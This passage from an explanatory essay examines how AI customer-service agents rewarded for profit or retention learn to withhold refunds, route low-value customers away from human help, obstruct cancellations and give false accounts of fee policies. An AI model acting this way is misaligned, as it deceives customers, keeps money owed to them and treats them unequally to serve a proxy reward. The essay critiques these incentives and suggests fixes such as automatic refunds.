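A company can remove this incentive by excluding money owed to customers from the reward. If the payment system sends every promised refund automatically, the agent can't save money by withholding one.

### Customers who are worth less

An agent that accurately maximises long-run profit will also give some people worse service. Suppose that handing a dispute to a human costs $5 and makes any customer two percentage points more likely to renew. For a customer with a $100 yearly margin, those two points are worth $6.67, which is more than the handover costs. For a customer with a $30 margin and the same retention rate, they are worth only $2. Even if both customers had the same double charge, the agent would learn to connect only the first one to a human.

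The predictions can then seem correct because the company acted on them. Customers with a low predicted value get worse service, more of them leave, and the records show that such customers rarely stay. To find out what good service would have done, the company has to give it to some of them at random. Yang and colleagues built this kind of randomness into their second experiment so that the newspaper could keep learning about subscribers whom the policy would otherwise have left out.

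Value predictions can also use characteristics unrelated to the complaint. The Globe's data, for instance, included subscribers' postcodes. Using postcodes may be harmless when a newspaper is deciding who gets a discount, but it is much harder to defend when a bank is deciding who can dispute a charge with a human agent.

Different levels of service aren't always unfair. Many people choose to pay extra for a faster queue, and a company with thin margins can't give everyone a personal adviser. But people who pay extra know what they are buying, while a customer with a low predicted value doesn't know about the prediction and is still owed the £60. Knox and van Oest's research also suggests that companies can misjudge who is worth helping, since the greatest losses came from refusing established customers who had complained before.

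### When the two kinds of value come together

A quick and correct refund usually makes the relationship more valuable to both the company and the customer, but obstructing a cancellation makes it more valuable only to the company. An agent trained to increase retention or profit will pursue the customer's interests only as far as they affect the company's.

Defenders of retention as a target can reply that it tracks good service much more closely when companies compete and customers can leave easily. If customers can cancel in one click and switch to a good rival just as quickly, a company can keep them only by being worth staying with. This is largely right, so rules like those in the Amazon settlement protect people who want to leave and also make retention a better measure of service, because fewer of the customers who stay are trapped.

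But customers also have to notice how well they were treated. Google's users learned about the quality of its ads because they saw them constantly. A customer may have a billing dispute only once in five years, and one who believes an agent's false account of the overdraft fee policy has no reason to switch. So a company could have excellent retention, even with strong competition and customers who are free to leave, while its agent keeps money that belongs to them.
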